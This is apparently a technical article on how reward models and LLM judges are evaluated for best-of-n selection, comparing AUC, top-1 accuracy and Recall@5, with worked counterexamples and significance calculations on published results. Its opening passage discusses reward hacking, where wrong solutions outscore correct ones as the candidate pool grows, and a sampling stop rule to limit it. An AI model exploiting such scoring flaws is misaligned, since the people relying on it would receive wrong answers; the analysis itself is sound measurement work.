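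The conditions for reward hacking were common. Correct solutions had the higher mean score in 89% of cases, and in 71% of all cases they had the higher mean while wrong solutions had the larger variance. But average accuracy kept rising up to 8,192 candidates for all four reward models in this table. All figures are in per cent, and the last two columns cover only the cases where the study found reward hacking.

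| Reward model | All cases, n = 32 | All cases, n = 8,192 | Hacking cases, n = 32 | Hacking cases, n = 8,192 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6 | 37.3 | 15.8 | 3.7 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-4B | 33.1 | 37.5 | 25.2 | 17.9 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 33.5 | 39.5 | 15.7 | 4.9 |
| RewardBench 2 model, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5 | 34.3 | 19.0 | 5.7 |

There are at least two reasons why this condition, though met in most cases, doesn't lower the average. One is that n* can be far larger than any realistic pool. The study's published means and variances describe whole datasets, so they give only a rough estimate of n* for a single problem. They imply an n* of about 4 for the reward model RAMO on Llama-3-8B's solutions to competition problems, but one at least in the billions for the Llama-based Skywork model on the same generator's GSM8K solutions.

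The other reason is that variance counts both tails, while best-of-n depends only on the upper one. On GSM8K, all six reward models' scores for wrong solutions had a longer lower tail. Some of the extra variance therefore comes from solutions with very low scores, which can't win. The Gaussian assumption is also only approximate. RAMO scored correct solutions to competition problems from another generator, Pythia-12B. A Gaussian distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test on these scores in 47% of cases, compared with 81% for a more flexible, skewed distribution.

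The study uses n* to decide when to stop sampling. Without correctness labels, its rule fits two Gaussian distributions to the scores and assumes the one with the higher mean represents the correct solutions. Sampling stops once that distribution has the smaller spread and the pool has reached the estimated n*, but never before 32 samples. With the smallest Skywork model and a budget of 8,192, the rule raised accuracy on the hacking cases from 3.7% to 7.9%. Overall accuracy was almost unchanged, at 37.3%, and computation fell by 28%.

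### What a high AUC does guarantee

When solutions are only correct or wrong, a scorer with an AUC of 1 makes the best possible selection, and its best-of-n accuracy equals pass@n. More generally, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly is optimal for best-of-n. The candidate it scores highest is the best in the pool, so no other scorer can return a better one.

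Unlike best-of-n selection, reinforcement learning depends on the distances between a reward model's scores. Razin and colleagues made a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores barely separated different outputs, and a language model trained with it improved more slowly than with less accurate reward models.

An AUC just below 1 still gives some protection, but less as the pool grows. Taking k = 1 in the lower bound on hit@k that Sun and colleagues proved, with p equal to 1 − AUC and an average of n(1 − π) wrong candidates, gives

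accuracy of best-of-n ≥ pass@n − n(1 − π)(1 − AUC).

With π = 0.3 and an AUC of 0.99, this guarantees an accuracy of 90% at n = 10 but only 30% at n = 100. The true accuracy can be nearly that low. For example, if the top-scoring 1% of wrong solutions outscore every correct one and the rest outscore none, the AUC is 0.99 but best-of-100 succeeds only about half the time. With an AUC of 0.8, the bound guarantees nothing even at n = 10.

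Similar arithmetic applies to tests with a single correct candidate. If that candidate beats each wrong one with probability p, it beats all m wrong ones with a probability between 1 − m(1 − p) and p. For p = 0.9 and seven wrong candidates, that is 30% to 90%. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that LLM judges of research agents were less accurate when picking a verified reference from a set with four to seven flawed alternatives than when judging one pair. Some drop is expected even if the judge is equally good at every comparison. Chance accuracy also falls, from 50% to between 12.5% and 20%.

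### Why benchmark scores can still predict selection

Despite these counterexamples, reward models that do well on a benchmark tend to select well. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on RewardBench 2, then used each to choose among 16 responses from one model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on seven tasks that included mathematics, programming, factual questions and following instructions. Across the reward models, the correlation between average benchmark score and average best-of-16 performance was 0.87.

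In most of RewardBench 2, a reward model must rank one good response above three bad ones. This puts more weight on the top of the ranking than AUC does. If 20% of bad responses outscore a certain good one, that response contributes 0.8 to AUC, but it beats three random bad responses only 0.8³, or 51%, of the time. The correlation therefore supports using a best-of-4 test to predict best-of-16 performance, but it is only indirect evidence that AUC predicts it.

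The correlation is compatible with the counterexamples because the strict and lenient scorers have the same AUC but differently shaped ROC curves, whereas the 113 reward models differ widely in overall quality. If the models' curves mostly differ in height and seldom cross, the better model on one measure will usually be better on the other. For example, when scores are Gaussian with equal spreads, raising the mean gap from 0.5 to 1 standard deviation raises the AUC from 0.64 to 0.76 and also raises best-of-n accuracy for every n above 1. Malik and colleagues did not publish ROC curves, so this explanation of their result is a guess.

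A correlation of 0.87 also leaves room for exceptions. A straight-line fit on the benchmark score accounts for about 76% of the variance in best-of-16 performance, so the benchmark can easily rank two reward models with similar scores in the wrong order. The correlation also does not show how a reward model performs in larger pools. The first Gaussian scorer above still beats a single sample at n = 16 and becomes harmful only when n is much larger.

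The link may be weaker on other tasks. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models recognise which of two good answers suits a particular user. They ranked six reward models by pairwise accuracy and by the quality of the answers each one chose from 16 candidates, as graded by a language model. The rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.26, compared with 0.09 for two earlier sets of personalised comparisons.

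Six models are too few to tell these correlations apart, or to distinguish either from zero. With six items, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The narrow confidence intervals that Ma and colleagues report for each model's accuracy don't reduce the uncertainty from comparing so few models. All six models also come from two families, Skywork and InternLM2. The result is a reason not to assume that 0.87 applies everywhere, but it doesn't show that the true correlation on personalised tasks is low.

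## When do the metrics disagree about which scorer is better?

On the artificial pool, every metric except top-1 accuracy (Acc@1) prefers scorer A to scorer B:

| Metric | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Acc@1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recall@5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Pairwise AUC | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| HumanWin | 1 | 0 |
| MeanWin | 1 | 0 |

The four metrics that favor A all reward it for ranking correct solutions above W2 to W5, so they are not independent evidence.

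### The largest possible disagreement

Suppose no two scores tie. If a wrong candidate ranks first, it outranks all |C| correct ones, so the scorer misorders at least |C| of the |C| · |W| correct-wrong pairs and its AUC can't exceed 1 − 1/|W|. If a correct candidate ranks first, it outranks all |W| wrong ones, which only guarantees an AUC of at least 1/|C|.

With five wrong candidates, the top choice must therefore be correct if the AUC is above 0.8, and with five correct ones, it must be wrong if the AUC is below 0.2. At any AUC from 0.2 to 0.8, the top choice can be either correct or wrong. The AUCs of Scorers A and B are exactly at these limits, so no two rankings of this pool could make Acc@1 and AUC disagree more.

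Most rankings are less extreme. There are 252 ways to order five correct and five wrong candidates by label, and these are the counts for four values of AUC:

| AUC | Possible rankings | With a wrong candidate first |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 18 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 18 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 6 |

Of the seven rankings with an AUC of 0.8, only scorer A's puts a wrong candidate first. But real scorers' rankings aren't random, so a scorer that always overrates a certain kind of persuasive mistake could produce A's ranking on problem after problem.

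The same limit applies to averages. If every pool has five wrong candidates, average Acc@1 is at least 1 − 5 · (1 − AUC). This is Sun and colleagues' bound for a shortlist of one. It guarantees nothing unless AUC is above 80%, and the best AUC on ExpertMath is 79.63%.

AUC is so insensitive to first place because it depends only on the average position of the correct candidates. Rendle (2019), in *Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling*, gives a formula for this. If the pool has n candidates and r̄ is the mean rank of the correct ones, counted from the top, then

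AUC = (n − (|C| − 1)/2 − r̄) / |W|.

Moving a correct candidate up past one wrong candidate adds 1/(|C| · |W|) to AUC, wherever in the ranking it happens. This increase is 0.04 in the artificial pool, so swapping W1 and C1 in scorer A's ranking would raise AUC only from 0.80 to 0.84, while raising Acc@1 from 0 to 1.

Recall@5 and AUC constrain each other more tightly in this pool. If the top five contain j correct solutions, these beat the j wrong ones outside the top five, which makes at least j² wins. The 5 − j wrong solutions in the top five likewise beat the 5 − j correct ones outside it. Writing R for Recall@5,

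R² ≤ AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − R)².

A scorer with a recall of 0.6 can have an AUC from 0.36 to 0.84, and one with a recall of 0.8 can have an AUC from 0.64 to 0.96. These ranges overlap, so the two metrics can also rank scorers differently.

The link between AUC and Recall@5 weakens as the number of wrong candidates grows. *On the Theories Behind Hard Negative Sampling for Recommendation* (2023) proves bounds on Recall@K from the partial AUC up to a false positive rate of K divided by the number of wrong candidates. In the artificial pool this rate is 5/5, so the partial AUC equals the full AUC. With 100 wrong candidates the rate is 0.05, and nearly all of the full AUC comes from parts of the ranking that Recall@5 ignores. The study finds no comparable connection between Recall@K and the full AUC. *Lower-Left Partial AUC* (2024) tightens the bounds by also cutting off the curve at a true positive rate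 of K divided by the number of correct candidates.

### One correct candidate in a large pool

When only one of n candidates is correct and it is ranked r, Rendle's formula for AUC becomes (n − r)/(n − 1). If the only correct solution is ranked 6th of 100, AUC is 94/99, or about 0.95, while Acc@1 and Recall@5 are both 0.

On a single problem with one correct candidate, the metrics cannot rank two scorers in opposite orders, because a better rank for the correct candidate raises each metric or leaves it unchanged. The metrics can disagree when averaged over several problems. Krichene and Rendle illustrate this in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* with three imaginary recommender systems. Each system ranks 10,000 items in five tests, and each test has one correct item.

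| Ranks of the correct item | AUC | Recall@10 | Recall@10 against 99 random wrong items |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.990 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 212, 2, 743, 5342, 1548 | 0.843 | 0.2 | 0.567 |
| 40, 40, 8437, 9266, 4482 | 0.555 | 0 | 0.400 |

The system with the best AUC never gets the correct item into the top ten. A user who looks at ten items would do better with the system that has one excellent result and four poor ones.

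The last column comes from the common shortcut of ranking the correct item against a small random sample of wrong ones. An item at rank 100 of 10,000 has 99 items above it, and a random sample of 99 wrong items contains on average only one of those. The correct item therefore ranks about second in the sample, and the system with the worst possible Recall@10 appears perfect.

Rendle proves that sampling leaves the expected AUC unchanged but makes the other metrics behave more like AUC. With one sampled wrong item, any metric that scores first place higher than second ranks the systems exactly as AUC does. In an experiment with film ratings, Krichene and Rendle found that metrics focused on the top of the list, when computed on samples, would have ranked the worst recommender as the best. They propose converting the rank in the sample to an estimated rank in the full list before computing the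 metric. Second place among 100 would then count as about rank 102 of 10,000.

The metrics may therefore agree on small pools because of the pools' size. An ExpertMath pool has only five wrong solutions, so close agreement there would be weak evidence that the metrics agree on pools with hundreds.

Acc@1 also treats many pairs of scorers as equal when AUC does not. If two scorers each pick a correct solution on 70% of problems and their errors are independent, they tie on Acc@1 on 58% of problems. *Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation* (Diaz, 2023) addresses this weakness in a related metric, reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the rank of the first correct item. It compares the rank of each scorer's first correct item, then of the second if those are equal, and so on until the ranks differ. On a single problem, this method never contradicts Acc@1, and it ranks scorer B above scorer A. But if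 each problem counts as one vote, the extra comparisons can outweigh the problems on which Acc@1 differs, and the average may favour a scorer that returns fewer correct solutions.

### Disagreements on ExpertMath

Son and colleagues compared twelve scorers on ExpertMath. These are their results for the three metrics that depend only on rank, in per cent:

| Scorer | Acc@1 | Recall@5 | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
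| CBU, GPT-OSS-120B | 76.27 | 83.04 | 79.63 |
| CBU, Qwen3-30B | 75.79 | 78.37 | 76.24 |
| CBU, GPT-OSS-20B | 74.59 | 82.46 | 79.18 |
| CBU, Qwen3-235B | 73.42 | 74.15 | 71.38 |
| LLM judge, GPT-OSS-20B | 72.13 | 72.06 | 69.03 |
| LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120B | 67.21 | 76.91 | 71.42 |
| Generative reward model, Qwen3-235B | 65.37 | 71.72 | 67.85 |
| LLM judge, Qwen3-235B | 62.59 | 80.02 | 69.48 |
| LLM judge, Qwen3-30B | 61.30 | 72.40 | 65.81 |
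| Generative reward model, Llama 3.3 | 43.47 | 55.36 | 49.57 |
| Reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 36.89 | 40.98 | 34.05 |
| Reward model, AceMath-72B | 8.20 | 29.85 | 20.75 |

All three metrics rank CBU with GPT-OSS-120B first and the same three reward models last. The twelve scorers form 66 pairs. Acc@1 and AUC disagree about which scorer is better in five pairs, and AUC and Recall@5 disagree in another five. Acc@1 and Recall@5 disagree in all ten of these pairs. AUC never disagrees with both of the other metrics, which makes sense because it covers the whole ranking, including the top.

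The two GPT-OSS judges form one of the ten pairs. The smaller judge leads by 4.9 points on Acc@1 and narrowly on HumanWin and MeanWin, while the larger one leads by 4.9 points on Recall@5 and 2.4 on AUC.

Which judge is better for selection depends on the size of the pool. If only two solutions are drawn from these pools, only AUC matters, and the larger judge would be ahead by about 1.3 points. When selecting from the whole pool, the smaller judge is ahead. Its lead may come from very few problems, since the two Acc@1 figures match 44 and 41 successes out of 61.

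### Does overconfidence explain the high Recall@5?

With Qwen3-235B, the LLM judge scores almost 6 points higher than CBU on Recall@5 but does worse on every other metric. Son and colleagues suggest that overconfident grading brings more correct solutions into the top five but makes the finer ranking less clear.

High grades alone can't have this effect, because adding the same amount to every grade leaves the ranking unchanged. Ties among the many grades near 10 could raise Recall@5 if the evaluation program listed correct solutions first. But this would also raise Acc@1, where the judge is 11 points behind CBU.

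A better test is to compare the shares of correct and wrong solutions that score above their pool's mean. The judge scores 90% of correct model-written solutions and 53% of wrong ones above the mean, so it resembles the lenient pass-or-fail scorer. CBU scores 52% of correct solutions and roughly 8% to 14% of wrong ones above it, so it resembles the strict scorer.

To see how much this accounts for, suppose that a pool contains the nine model-written solutions and that the ranking within each group, above and below the mean, is random. Suppose also that each solution falls above the mean independently, with a rate of 11% for wrong solutions under CBU. The three metrics would then be roughly as follows, in per cent:

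| Qwen3-235B | Acc@1 | Recall@5 | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLM judge, estimated | 59 | 73 | 69 |
| LLM judge, published | 62.6 | 80.0 | 69.5 |
| CBU, estimated | 80 | 71 | 71 |
| CBU, published | 73.4 | 74.2 | 71.4 |

The estimate reproduces the direction of all three differences. The judge's upper group contains most of the correct solutions, which helps its Recall@5, but also many wrong ones, one of which often ranks first. CBU's upper group has a smaller share of wrong solutions, but about half of the correct ones are in its lower group, along with most of the wrong ones. These correct solutions can take only the places in the top five that the upper group leaves open. This difference in grouping accounts for about 2 points of the judge's 6-point lead on Recall@5. The rest must come from the order within the groups or from differences between problems.

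An overconfident judge gets a high Recall@5 only if it also gives high grades to nearly all the correct solutions. The grades of Qwen3-30B, the other Qwen judge, also cluster near 10, and it also scores 53% of wrong solutions above the mean, but its Recall@5 is 6 points below CBU's.

Another result suggests that the Qwen3-235B judge and CBU detect different things. Son and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier to predict whether a solution is correct from its scores. With Qwen3-235B, the classifier's accuracy was 66.67% using the judge's score, 72.69% using CBU's and 79.65% using both. With the other three models, adding the judge's score to CBU's improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. The largest gain from combining scorers came from the pair whose metrics disagreed most clearly. The classifier labels individual solutions instead of ranking a pool, so the gain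 may not fully carry over to best-of-n.

### A ranking that would be better upside down

The AceMath reward model is last on every metric, but its ranking is still very informative. Reversing it would raise AUC from 20.75% to 79.25%, only 0.4 points below the best in the table. Recall@5 would rise from 29.85% to at least 70%, because 70.15% of the correct solutions are outside the original top five. The effect on Acc@1 is unknown because it depends on how often the lowest-scored solution is correct.

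AceMath's result is probably so far below chance because the model responds to some feature that is more common in this dataset's wrong solutions. The Qwen2.5-Math reward model, at 34.05%, is also well below chance, so it may have the same problem. Son and colleagues attribute AceMath's result to a smaller compute budget, but that can't be the whole cause of a result this far below chance. AceMath is also deterministic, so averaging 64 runs would not change its scores.

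This is an inference from the published averages, and it doesn't identify the feature. The three rank-based metrics differ in how clearly they show the pattern. An Acc@1 of 8% could come from a scorer that ranks a wrong solution first but orders the rest well, as scorer A does, but the low AUC rules that out.

### The same separation with a different Acc@1

Comparing datasets introduces another source of disagreement. The contest problems in Son and colleagues' further tests come from a set called Daft-Math. The two graduate-level sets come from RealMath, a method that turns theorems from mathematics papers into questions. These are the results for the GPT-OSS-20B judge and CBU, with ExpertMath for comparison, in per cent:

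| Dataset | Judge, Acc@1 | Judge, AUC | CBU, Acc@1 | CBU, AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ExpertMath | 72.13 | 69.03 | 74.59 | 79.18 |
| Daft-Math | 93.51 | 69.14 | 85.58 | 63.98 |
| RealMath, first set | 42.79 | 51.29 | 79.22 | 62.03 |
| RealMath, second set | 44.96 | 48.76 | 72.13 | 69.83 |

The judge separates correct from wrong solutions equally well on ExpertMath and Daft-Math, with an AUC of 69% on both, but its Acc@1 is 21 points higher on Daft-Math. CBU's AUC is 15 points lower on Daft-Math than on ExpertMath, but its Acc@1 is 11 points higher.

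Contest pools probably contain a larger share of correct solutions, which would produce this pattern. Consider a pass-or-fail scorer that accepts 70% of correct solutions and 32% of wrong ones, which gives an AUC of 0.69. If it returns a random accepted solution, that solution is correct about 64% of the time in a pool with four correct and five wrong solutions, and about 95% of the time in a pool with nine correct and one wrong.

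The two RealMath sets differ in how the researchers obtained the related questions that CBU needs. For the first set they used theorems from earlier papers cited as related work, and for the second they had Gemini 3 Pro write variants. CBU's Acc@1 is 7 points higher on the first set, but its AUC is 8 points higher on the second.

Pool composition probably doesn't explain this reversal. The judge's AUC is close to 50% on both sets, so its Acc@1 should be near the share of correct solutions in each pool. That Acc@1 is almost the same on both sets, which suggests the shares are similar. The shape of CBU's ranking is a likelier cause. On the first set, CBU may give a few correct solutions high scores and barely separate the rest, as the strict scorer does. The missing tie rule for Acc@1 could have a similar effect if many candidates score 0.

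The RealMath labels are also uncertain. The researchers kept only questions on which Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and Grok 4 agreed about the answer, and an LLM judge then labelled the solutions. Son and colleagues say that these sets can't establish CBU's value on their own. However, mistakes shared by LLM judges would tend to favour the LLM judge that is compared with CBU, so they are unlikely to explain CBU's lead.

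### Agreement across 24 reward models

The disagreements above are easier to find by looking for them than to come across in a large comparison. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward model configurations on 1,097 tasks, each with four responses in different styles, such as formal and terse or casual and long. Each response is the most suitable of the four for its own version of the prompt. The paper reports pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the suitable response outscores an unsuitable one, and best-of-4 accuracy, which requires the suitable response to outscore all three others. A tie counts as a failure in both.

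The two metrics order the configurations almost identically. They agree on 272 of the 276 pairs, and the other four are neighbours in both rankings:

| Configurations | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-4 accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3-8B) / Qwen3-235B, listwise | 69.97 / 69.77 | 49.16 / 49.27 |
| Skywork V2 (Llama-3.1-8B) / DeepSeek-V3.2, listwise | 67.99 / 67.83 | 46.62 / 46.75 |
| Qwen3-8B, EndoRM / Qwen2.5-7B, listwise | 59.89 / 58.23 | 36.10 / 36.84 |
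| Llama-3.1-8B, listwise / RM-Mistral-7B | 50.08 / 50.01 | 24.88 / 25.15 |

A listwise configuration ranks all four responses together, while EndoRM scores each response by the probabilities the language model assigns to its text. The pairwise difference exceeds 0.2 points only in the third reversal.

The treatment of ties does not explain the agreement. It mainly lowers the scores of the five configurations that grade each response separately from 1 to 10, and without those five, the two metrics still agree on 167 of the remaining 171 pairs.

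Zhou and Li nevertheless warn that high pairwise accuracy need not lead to good best-of-n selection. They are right in principle, since a pairwise accuracy of 70% is compatible with a best-of-4 accuracy anywhere from 10% to 70%. If scores were Gaussian with equal spreads, best-of-4 accuracy would be about 47%, close to the best model's 49%. The tested models evidently differ much more in overall quality than in how their errors are distributed.

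The metrics also have less room to disagree on this test than on ExpertMath, because each task has only four candidates and one right choice. As with Krichene and Rendle's recommenders, the metrics can contradict each other only when they are averaged over tasks. Some of this is visible when comparing types of task. The best model's pairwise accuracy is nearly the same for chat and safety prompts, at 73.10% and 73.24%, but its best-of-4 accuracy is 56.11% for chat and 53.38% for safety.

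The metrics can disagree more when a benchmark grades the whole order. *IdeaReward* (2026) uses groups of four research ideas ranked from best to worst, and its pairwise metric counts all six pairs in a group. An evaluator that swaps only the two best ideas gets five of the six pairs right but scores 0 on top-1 accuracy, while one that finds the best idea and reverses the other three scores 1 with only three pairs right.

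Zhou and Li's third metric, ranking consistency, orders the scorers very differently. It is the share of cases in which three paraphrases of a prompt lead to identical rankings. Skywork V2 on Qwen3-8B and the listwise Qwen3-235B are almost equal on both accuracy metrics, but the first has a consistency of 57.95% and the second 16.34%. Close agreement between two accuracy metrics is therefore weak evidence that a scorer would make the same choice if the user reworded the request.

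### When an improvement moves two metrics in opposite directions

Metrics can also disagree about whether a change to one scorer helped. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg recalibrated five judges' scores with response length as an added input. On average, recovery rose by 2.6 percentage points, but the share of untied pairs ranked in the right order fell by 3.7 points.

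Landesberg says that length improved recovery by breaking ties, but that these decisions did not follow quality. But recovery already assumes random tie-breaking, so decisions unrelated to quality would not improve it on average. A weak relationship between length and quality would explain both changes.

Suppose a judge scores 60% of pairs as ties and orders 75% of the others correctly. Breaking every tie by response length, which is right 55% of the time, lowers accuracy on untied pairs from 75% to 63%, because the harder pairs that were tied now count. With half credit for ties, accuracy rises from 60% to 63%. The judge has become slightly better at choosing between two responses, but it looks much worse on the metric that excludes ties.

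## How large must a difference between two scorers be to count?

On ExpertMath, the smaller GPT-OSS judge leads the larger one by 4.9 points on Acc@1, which may be only three problems. A different set of 70 similar problems could easily reverse that order. The standard error measures this variation as the standard deviation a result would have if researchers repeated the study many times with new problems. A difference of less than about two standard errors is compatible with the two scorers being equally good.

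### Why the problem is the unit of sampling

For predicting performance on new problems, seventy pools of ten provide at most 70 independent tests, even though they contain 700 candidates and 1,750 correct-wrong pairs. A scorer's error about a problem may affect its scores for several of that problem's solutions. Pairs also share candidates. In the artificial pool, W1 belongs to five pairs, and scorer A gets all five wrong because of a single mistake about W1.

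Variants of one problem belong in one group for the same reason. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many similar problems from each grade-school template. A small mathematics model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals, which treat all problems as independent, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

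The textbook formula says that grouping multiplies the standard error by

√(1 + (V − 1) · ρ),

where V is the number of variants per source and ρ is the correlation between results on variants of the same source. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, so two variants per problem would raise the standard error by about a third. For ten variants, the formula gives a factor of 2.8, while Qiu observed about 3.5. The 100 different templates were a large share of the 250 available, which made the comparison score unusually steady.

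*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) groups paraphrases of a question in the same way. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

### The noise of an uninformative scorer

If a scorer assigns random scores without ties, we can calculate the noise exactly. On a pool of five correct and five wrong candidates, Acc@1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 0.5. The number of correct candidates in the top five has a standard deviation of 0.83, and dividing by five gives 0.17 for Recall@5. For AUC, the earlier formula gives 0.19. Averaging over 70 problems divides all three by √70:

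| Metric | Standard deviation on one problem | Standard error over 70 problems |
|---|---:|---:|
| Acc@1 | 0.50 | 6.0 points |
| Pairwise AUC | 0.19 | 2.3 points |
| Recall@5 | 0.17 | 2.0 points |

HumanWin and MeanWin are also yes-or-no results apart from ties, so near 50% they are about as noisy as Acc@1.

The AUC formula comes from counting overlaps between pairs. Each pair is a coin toss with variance 1/4. Two pairs that share a candidate have a covariance of 1/12, because a random candidate outscores both of two others with probability 1/3, not 1/4. Each pair shares its correct candidate with |W| − 1 other pairs and its wrong one with |C| − 1. The variance of the number of wins is therefore

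|C| · |W| · [1/4 + (|C| + |W| − 2)/12],

and dividing by (|C| · |W|)² gives a variance of (|C| + |W| + 1) / (12 · |C| · |W|) for AUC, whose square root is the earlier formula.

The 25 pairs in a pool carry about as much information as seven independent pairs, so treating all 1,750 pairs as independent would give a standard error of 1.2 points, about half the true value. An average over seven independent pairs still varies much less than the result of a single comparison. If scores are Gaussian with equal spreads, detecting a small advantage over chance takes about three times as many problems with Acc@1 as with AUC.

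Real scorers can be noisier, because they may do well on some problems and badly on others. If a scorer's true AUC varies between problems with a standard deviation of 0.2, this variation alone contributes 2.4 points to the standard error over 70 problems. Adding candidates to each pool does not reduce this contribution.

### The headline gain on ExpertMath

With GPT-OSS-120B, replacing the LLM judge with CBU raised Acc@1 from 67.2% to 76.3%, and Son and colleagues print no interval for this gain. The variance of a yes-or-no result with success rate p is p(1 − p). If both figures covered 70 problems, the unpaired standard error of the difference would be

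√(0.672 · 0.328/70 + 0.763 · 0.237/70) = 0.076,

or 7.6 points. The gain of 9.1 points is 1.2 standard errors, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 24 points.

The AUC gain of 8.2 points is harder to assess, because its standard error depends on how much AUC varies from problem to problem. If both scorers' AUCs varied as much as a random scorer's, the standard error would be 3.2 points, and the gain would be 2.5 standard errors. If they had the largest spread possible for numbers between 0 and 1, the standard error would be 7.2 points, and the gain would be 1.1 standard errors.

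### Paired comparisons

These calculations don't account for both scorers having ranked the same pools. McNemar's test does, by counting only the problems on which exactly one of the two scorers picks a correct solution. If the scorers are equally good, each has a 50% chance of being the correct one on any of these problems.

Suppose a new scorer succeeds on 10 problems where the old one fails, and fails on 4 where the old one succeeds. On the other 56 problems they do equally well. The gain is 6/70, or 8.6 points. A split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 has a probability of 0.18 with a fair coin, so this p-value is well above the usual threshold of 0.05. With b wins and c losses on N problems, the paired standard error is

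√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N,

which is 5.2 points here. At the same rates of winning and losing, a study would need about 210 problems for an 80% chance of a significant result.

The ExpertMath gain in Acc@1 is also about six problems out of 70. If CBU won six problems and lost none, p would be 0.03, but with seven wins and one loss it would be 0.07. The gain is therefore significant only if CBU chose a correct solution to every problem where the judge did, which seems unlikely for two such different methods. CBU has the higher Acc@1 with all four models, but those comparisons use the same problems and candidates, so they are not independent.

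The evidence for the HumanWin gain is much stronger. With the same model, HumanWin rose from 34 of 70 problems with the judge to 58 with CBU. CBU failed on 12 problems, so it lost to the judge on at most 12. Even in that worst case, with 36 wins and 12 losses for CBU, p is about 0.0007, assuming no ties received half credit.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found across more than 100,000 pairs of models that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's own accuracy, √(p(1 − p)/N). At 70% accuracy on 70 problems, this rule of thumb gives 5.5 points, so a difference would have to reach about 11 points to be significant. Wang's models answered questions instead of ranking solutions, but the estimate is close to the 5.2 points in the example above. Two scorers that usually pick the same candidate would have a smaller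 standard error.

### Missing denominators

Not all the printed percentages seem to cover 70 problems. The GPT-OSS-120B judge's HumanWin of 48.57% is 34/70, but its Acc@1 of 67.21% matches 41/61, and CBU's 76.27% matches 45/59. Some metrics may therefore leave out some problems, for example because a model produced no usable score. With 61 and 59 problems, the unpaired standard error of CBU's gain over the judge would be 8.2 points. If CBU's 59 problems are the judge's 61 minus two, CBU would have 45 to 47 successes on all 61, and the gain would be between 6.6 and 9.8 points.

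Son and colleagues may instead have counted each problem once per variant. ExpertMath has 122 variants, twice 61, and they write that they average over variants. The Acc@1 values of 74.59% for CBU with GPT-OSS-20B (91/122) and 36.89% for the Qwen2.5-Math reward model (45/122) are possible with 122 results but not with 61. CBU's 76.27% would then be 90/118, with four variants missing. The judge's result could still include every problem, but problems with two variants would count double. Treating the 122 results as independent would also make the standard error too small, because a judge's ranking of the solutions does not depend on the variants.

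Both explanations are inferences from rounded percentages, and neither fits every value. The Qwen3-235B judge's 62.59% matches no whole number out of 61, 70 or 122, perhaps because tied candidates received fractional credit. Son and colleagues do not explain the denominators in the version they posted on 6 February 2026. They repeat the gain in their abstract on the ICLR website, again without an interval or a note on missing problems. But they say their supplementary file contains the code and the parsed model outputs, which should allow a paired test.

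A few missing answers can change whether a result is significant. In *Selecting or Solving?*, GPT-5.6 Sol returned no pick on 3 of 1,837 questions because the videos failed to decode. Under the rule that credits only answers from the candidate pool, the paper reports two p-values for the model's lead over the majority vote: 0.043 with these questions left out and 0.059 with them counted as wrong.

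### Repeated runs and wrong labels

LLM judges and CBU can give a different score each time they run. Son and colleagues compared average scores from smaller sets of their 64 runs with the averages over all 64. With at least eight runs, the mean error stayed below 0.05 of the scale, or half a grade for a judge. This is the error in a candidate's score, not in Acc@1, and half a grade can change which of two close candidates ranks first. The comparison also treats the 64-run average as exact, but if a candidate leads the model to solve a variant half of the time, its CBU score still has a standard error of 0.06 after 64 answers, compared with 0.18 after eight.

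Averaging results over repeated runs makes comparisons more precise. For a model with 50% accuracy on the 164 HumanEval problems, Wang estimates that the smallest significant difference is 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging. ExpertMath averages the scores from 64 runs before selection, so it evaluates a 64-run scorer. If the scorer will be run only once in use, the evaluation should select a candidate separately with each run and then average the 64 values of Acc@1. Either way, more runs do not remove the uncertainty that comes from having few problems.

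Wrong labels cause errors that a standard error does not include. Suppose that a share e₁ of the candidates labelled correct are really wrong, a share e₂ of those labelled wrong are really correct, and the mistakes are unrelated to the scores. Then

measured AUC = ½ + (1 − e₁ − e₂) · (true AUC − ½).

If 5% of the labels in each group are wrong at random, a true AUC of 0.80 appears as 0.77, and the difference between two scorers shrinks by a tenth. Random errors therefore tend to hide a difference without reversing it. Mistakes that labellers share with one of the scorers are more serious, because they can create a difference that doesn't exist. Testing on more problems would only make that false difference look more certain.

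Statistical corrections for wrong labels require assumptions. *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis in the Presence of an Imperfect Reference* (2026) estimates AUC when the reference labels are imperfect. In one of its simulations, a method whose assumptions fitted the data poorly produced intervals that contained the true AUC too rarely. A second expert could check a random sample of labels to estimate the error rates directly.

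### Choosing the metric after seeing the results

If two equally good scorers are compared on five independent metrics, there is a 23% chance that at least one metric shows a significant difference at the 5% level. The five metrics here are related, so the chance is lower, but it is still above 5%. The choice of metric can also change which scorer ranks higher: of the two GPT-OSS judges, the smaller scores higher on Acc@1 and the larger on AUC.

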